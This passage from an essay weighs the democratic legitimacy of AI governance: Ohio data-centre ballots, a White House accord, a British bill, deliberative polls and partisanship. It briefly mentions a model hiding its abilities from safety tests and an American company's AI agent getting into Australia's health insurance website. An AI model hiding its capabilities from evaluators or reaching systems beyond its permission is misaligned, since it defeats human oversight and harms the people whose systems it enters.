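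A vote on a data center can also be misread as a verdict on AI. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign in Upper Sandusky, told the press that she did not oppose AI or development in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Her town's 77% vote should not be counted as support for pausing frontier models, which was not on the ballot. Such votes should be read narrowly, but they are no less legitimate as decisions about data centers. Politicians make the same mistake when they treat a victory won on petrol prices as permission to deregulate AI.

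Voters' limited expertise is a more serious worry, since few could judge whether a safety test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. Frank LaRose, Ohio's chief elections official, complained about local recall campaigns, calling recall a "blunt instrument" and urging people to find constructive ways to engage. But people turn to such measures when officials give them no better way to be heard. LaRose was speaking just after leaders in Union, Ohio, had unanimously approved a data centre at a meeting with no public comment on the agenda. The mayor had no formal plans to hear from residents, according to WHIO's *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*.

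Specialists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, though they disagree widely. They have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, so voters can reasonably decide that question and leave the design of tests to specialists. Lack of expertise is still a valid objection when campaigners write technical details into criminal law, as the trouble over defining superintelligence shows.

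The hardest problem is that decisions made in one country affect people elsewhere who have no vote there. Scharpf's example was the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French people out of work. Frontier AI has similar effects. An American company's agent got into Australia's public health insurance website, but Australians cannot vote in American elections. American campaigns give more power to Americans, and Zürn (2012) warns in *The politicization of world politics and its effects* that greater public involvement in world politics may preserve the unequal representation of rich and poor countries.

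Restraint can also hurt people abroad. Bernie Sanders's data centre bill would deny chips to any country without comparable laws, while about three-quarters of Nigerians in one poll wanted more AI data centres. Supporters of American campaigns can reply that foreigners would have no say without them either, because a few executives would decide for them. A strict American law might protect Australians from American AI agents. That would improve outcomes for Australians without giving them a say in the decision. To have a say, they would need an international agreement in which their government had a real voice.

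### Three decisions compared

The September accord, a ballot in Piqua, Ohio, and Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament each do well on a different test.

| Decision | Input | Throughput | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Poor: company leaders and the administration agreed it | Poor: no public rules for choosing auditors | Best of the three: six developers have set dates for safety measures |
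| Piqua ballot | Good: residents petitioned and voted | Mixed: an open vote, but only yes or no | Unclear: the data centre may go ahead |
| Sobel's bill | Weak: support from some lawmakers, no public vote | Fairly good: a public draft and a public reply from ministers | Poor: no law |

The guests AP named at the White House lunch were technology executives and senior Republicans. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, rather than Sam Altman, signed for OpenAI. Brockman had helped fund the campaign against stricter AI laws. The one-page agreement contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the outside auditors and what standards they will use.

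Consultation came afterwards, through a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. It would talk to consumer, public interest and religious groups and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The companies have promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, so the finished report may come too late to influence them.

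The accord has still produced commitments faster than anything Congress has managed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of December. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the accord has so far produced promises more than results.

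The signatories disagree about the accord's role. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. If Congress adopts Sacks's view, an agreement with almost no public input could take the place of a law. Good audits would not fully solve that problem, because outsiders could not easily judge their quality.

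The original approval of Meta's data centre in Piqua had a reasonable claim to legitimacy based on its expected benefits. The city expected more than 1,000 construction jobs and 100 permanent jobs paying an average of $100,000, according to WHIO's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua*. Meta also pledged $8 million for the police and fire services.

But officials handled the process badly. WHIO's *‘We’ve been ignored;’ Community gathers for another protest against data center plans* reported that a non-disclosure agreement hid the company's name even after the commission had approved the project. Commissioners also used an emergency vote to skip the usual readings. More than 70% of voters then chose to recall three of them, according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). One voter told the station that officials seemed to have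 done the project "sneakily". Schmidt's theory would predict this reaction, though some residents would have opposed the data center however well officials had treated them.

The ballot gave residents the say they had lacked, but its effect is uncertain. WVXU describes a complete ban, while WYSO says the ban applies only to facilities above 25 megawatts. The city's statement refers to facilities that meet "specific criteria", which fits WYSO's account better. Officials did not know whether the ban covered the Meta project, and residents will vote on another amendment to the same part of the charter on 2 February, according to WHIO's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026). Meta can train its models elsewhere whatever happens in Piqua.

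Sobel's bill, by contrast, had an open text but no popular vote. ControlAI published its draft months before Sobel introduced the bill, so critics could examine every definition, and ministers had to explain in public why they opposed it. But its supporters in Parliament had only a weak mandate, because most members of the House of Lords are unelected and Labour's manifesto had promised regulation, not a ban. The government's control of the timetable then kept MPs from debating the bill properly, a failure of throughput that ControlAI did not cause.

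Companies and unions send legislators draft clauses, so a bill written by a campaign group may be less improper than it seems, and ControlAI's authorship is at least public. Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has also shared a draft with congressional offices in both American parties. Without their own specialists to check such texts, legislators in both countries may replace dependence on the industry with dependence on one of its critics.

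The bill's reliance on national security could make a ban more likely but less open to public scrutiny. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments are readier to restrict a technology on those grounds, even at an economic cost. But security agencies do much of their work in secret, so a law that began as a public draft could end up with rules and enforcement that the public never sees.

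### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A ballot lets everyone take part but does not require anyone to study the question. Scharpf saw public deliberation as a possible way to connect input and output legitimacy, because people who have to listen to evidence and to one another may make better choices. Citizens' assemblies apply this idea to a small group. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. They then brief the members, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample before and after the discussions and do not ask participants to agree on a position.

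Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents in late 2025, in partnership with Meta, Microsoft and several other companies. People from the United States and India read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk work such as research but wary of them in medicine and finance. Safeguards such as asking the user for approval made them more willing to accept agents. The poll was meant to advise companies on their products, so no government had to respond, and nobody asked the participants whether frontier development should stop.

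Respondents to the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey read arguments about AI but did not question experts or talk to each other, so the survey was not a deliberative poll.

In an earlier example, from Taiwan, the government acted. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together 447 people online to discuss false information, including fraudulent advertisements made with AI. The participants supported requiring platforms to verify advertisers, and a law passed that July included such a duty. The ministry had the power to prepare legislation, and the problem was familiar and fairly narrow. Neither would be true of an assembly on superintelligence convened by a campaign group.

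Choosing people by lot answers two objections to popular pressure, because organised groups cannot fill the assembly with their supporters and members have time to learn. The organisers still influence the question and the briefings. An assembly told mainly about extinction would probably reach different conclusions from one told mainly about cancer research. People who were not chosen also never hear the discussion, so they may see the members as one more panel making decisions for them.

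### If AI becomes a partisan issue

AI has not yet divided ordinary Americans as it has divided their leaders. An organiser in Piqua said that as many Democrats as Republicans were signing the petitions, according to WHIO's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026). Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that almost 80% of Republicans nationally would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1", while the Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Voters who take their views from party leaders could soon become divided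 too.

Rules that depend on a president are the easiest to undo. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his successor could drop the September accord just as quickly. A statute is harder to undo, but how much harder depends partly on who would lose from its repeal. Barack Obama's health insurance law passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people would have lost their insurance. Australia's carbon price, which Labor introduced in 2012, lasted two years before a conservative government abolished it.

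A limit on frontier models looks more like the carbon price. Companies would notice the cost every day, while the benefit would be a disaster that did not happen, and nobody could identify the people it saved. Such a limit would need support from both parties more than a law that sends voters money would.

Cross-party support seems to help laws last. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 passed with only a handful of MPs against it and stayed in force under five Conservative prime ministers. In October 2025, however, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it. The agreement between the parties had lasted 17 years, which would be a very long time in AI, but it did not bind the next generation of politicians.

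The kind of rule also matters. Zürn expects politics to divide increasingly between people who favour international authority and those who put the national community first. Sanders's proposed treaty and Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" fit that division closely. Nationalists have much less reason to object to a domestic testing law, and Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already proposed testing programmes. A treaty may protect better against superintelligence, but it may also be the first measure to lose Republican support.

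Rules with broad support are usually weaker. Wiblin thinks both parties might agree to protect models from theft and tighten export controls, and perhaps to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents to Congress. The rule on theft could make companies fix their security before training more powerful models, but those that complied could then go on to train them. Democrats could hold out for a stronger law and pass it alone if they won the presidency and enough seats in Congress, but laboratories might then wait for the next election instead of changing their plans. People who expect superintelligence within three years may reasonably accept that risk, because a pause lasting one presidential term would cover the years they fear most. Whether the other party will keep the law should matter much more to people who expect superintelligence in twenty years.
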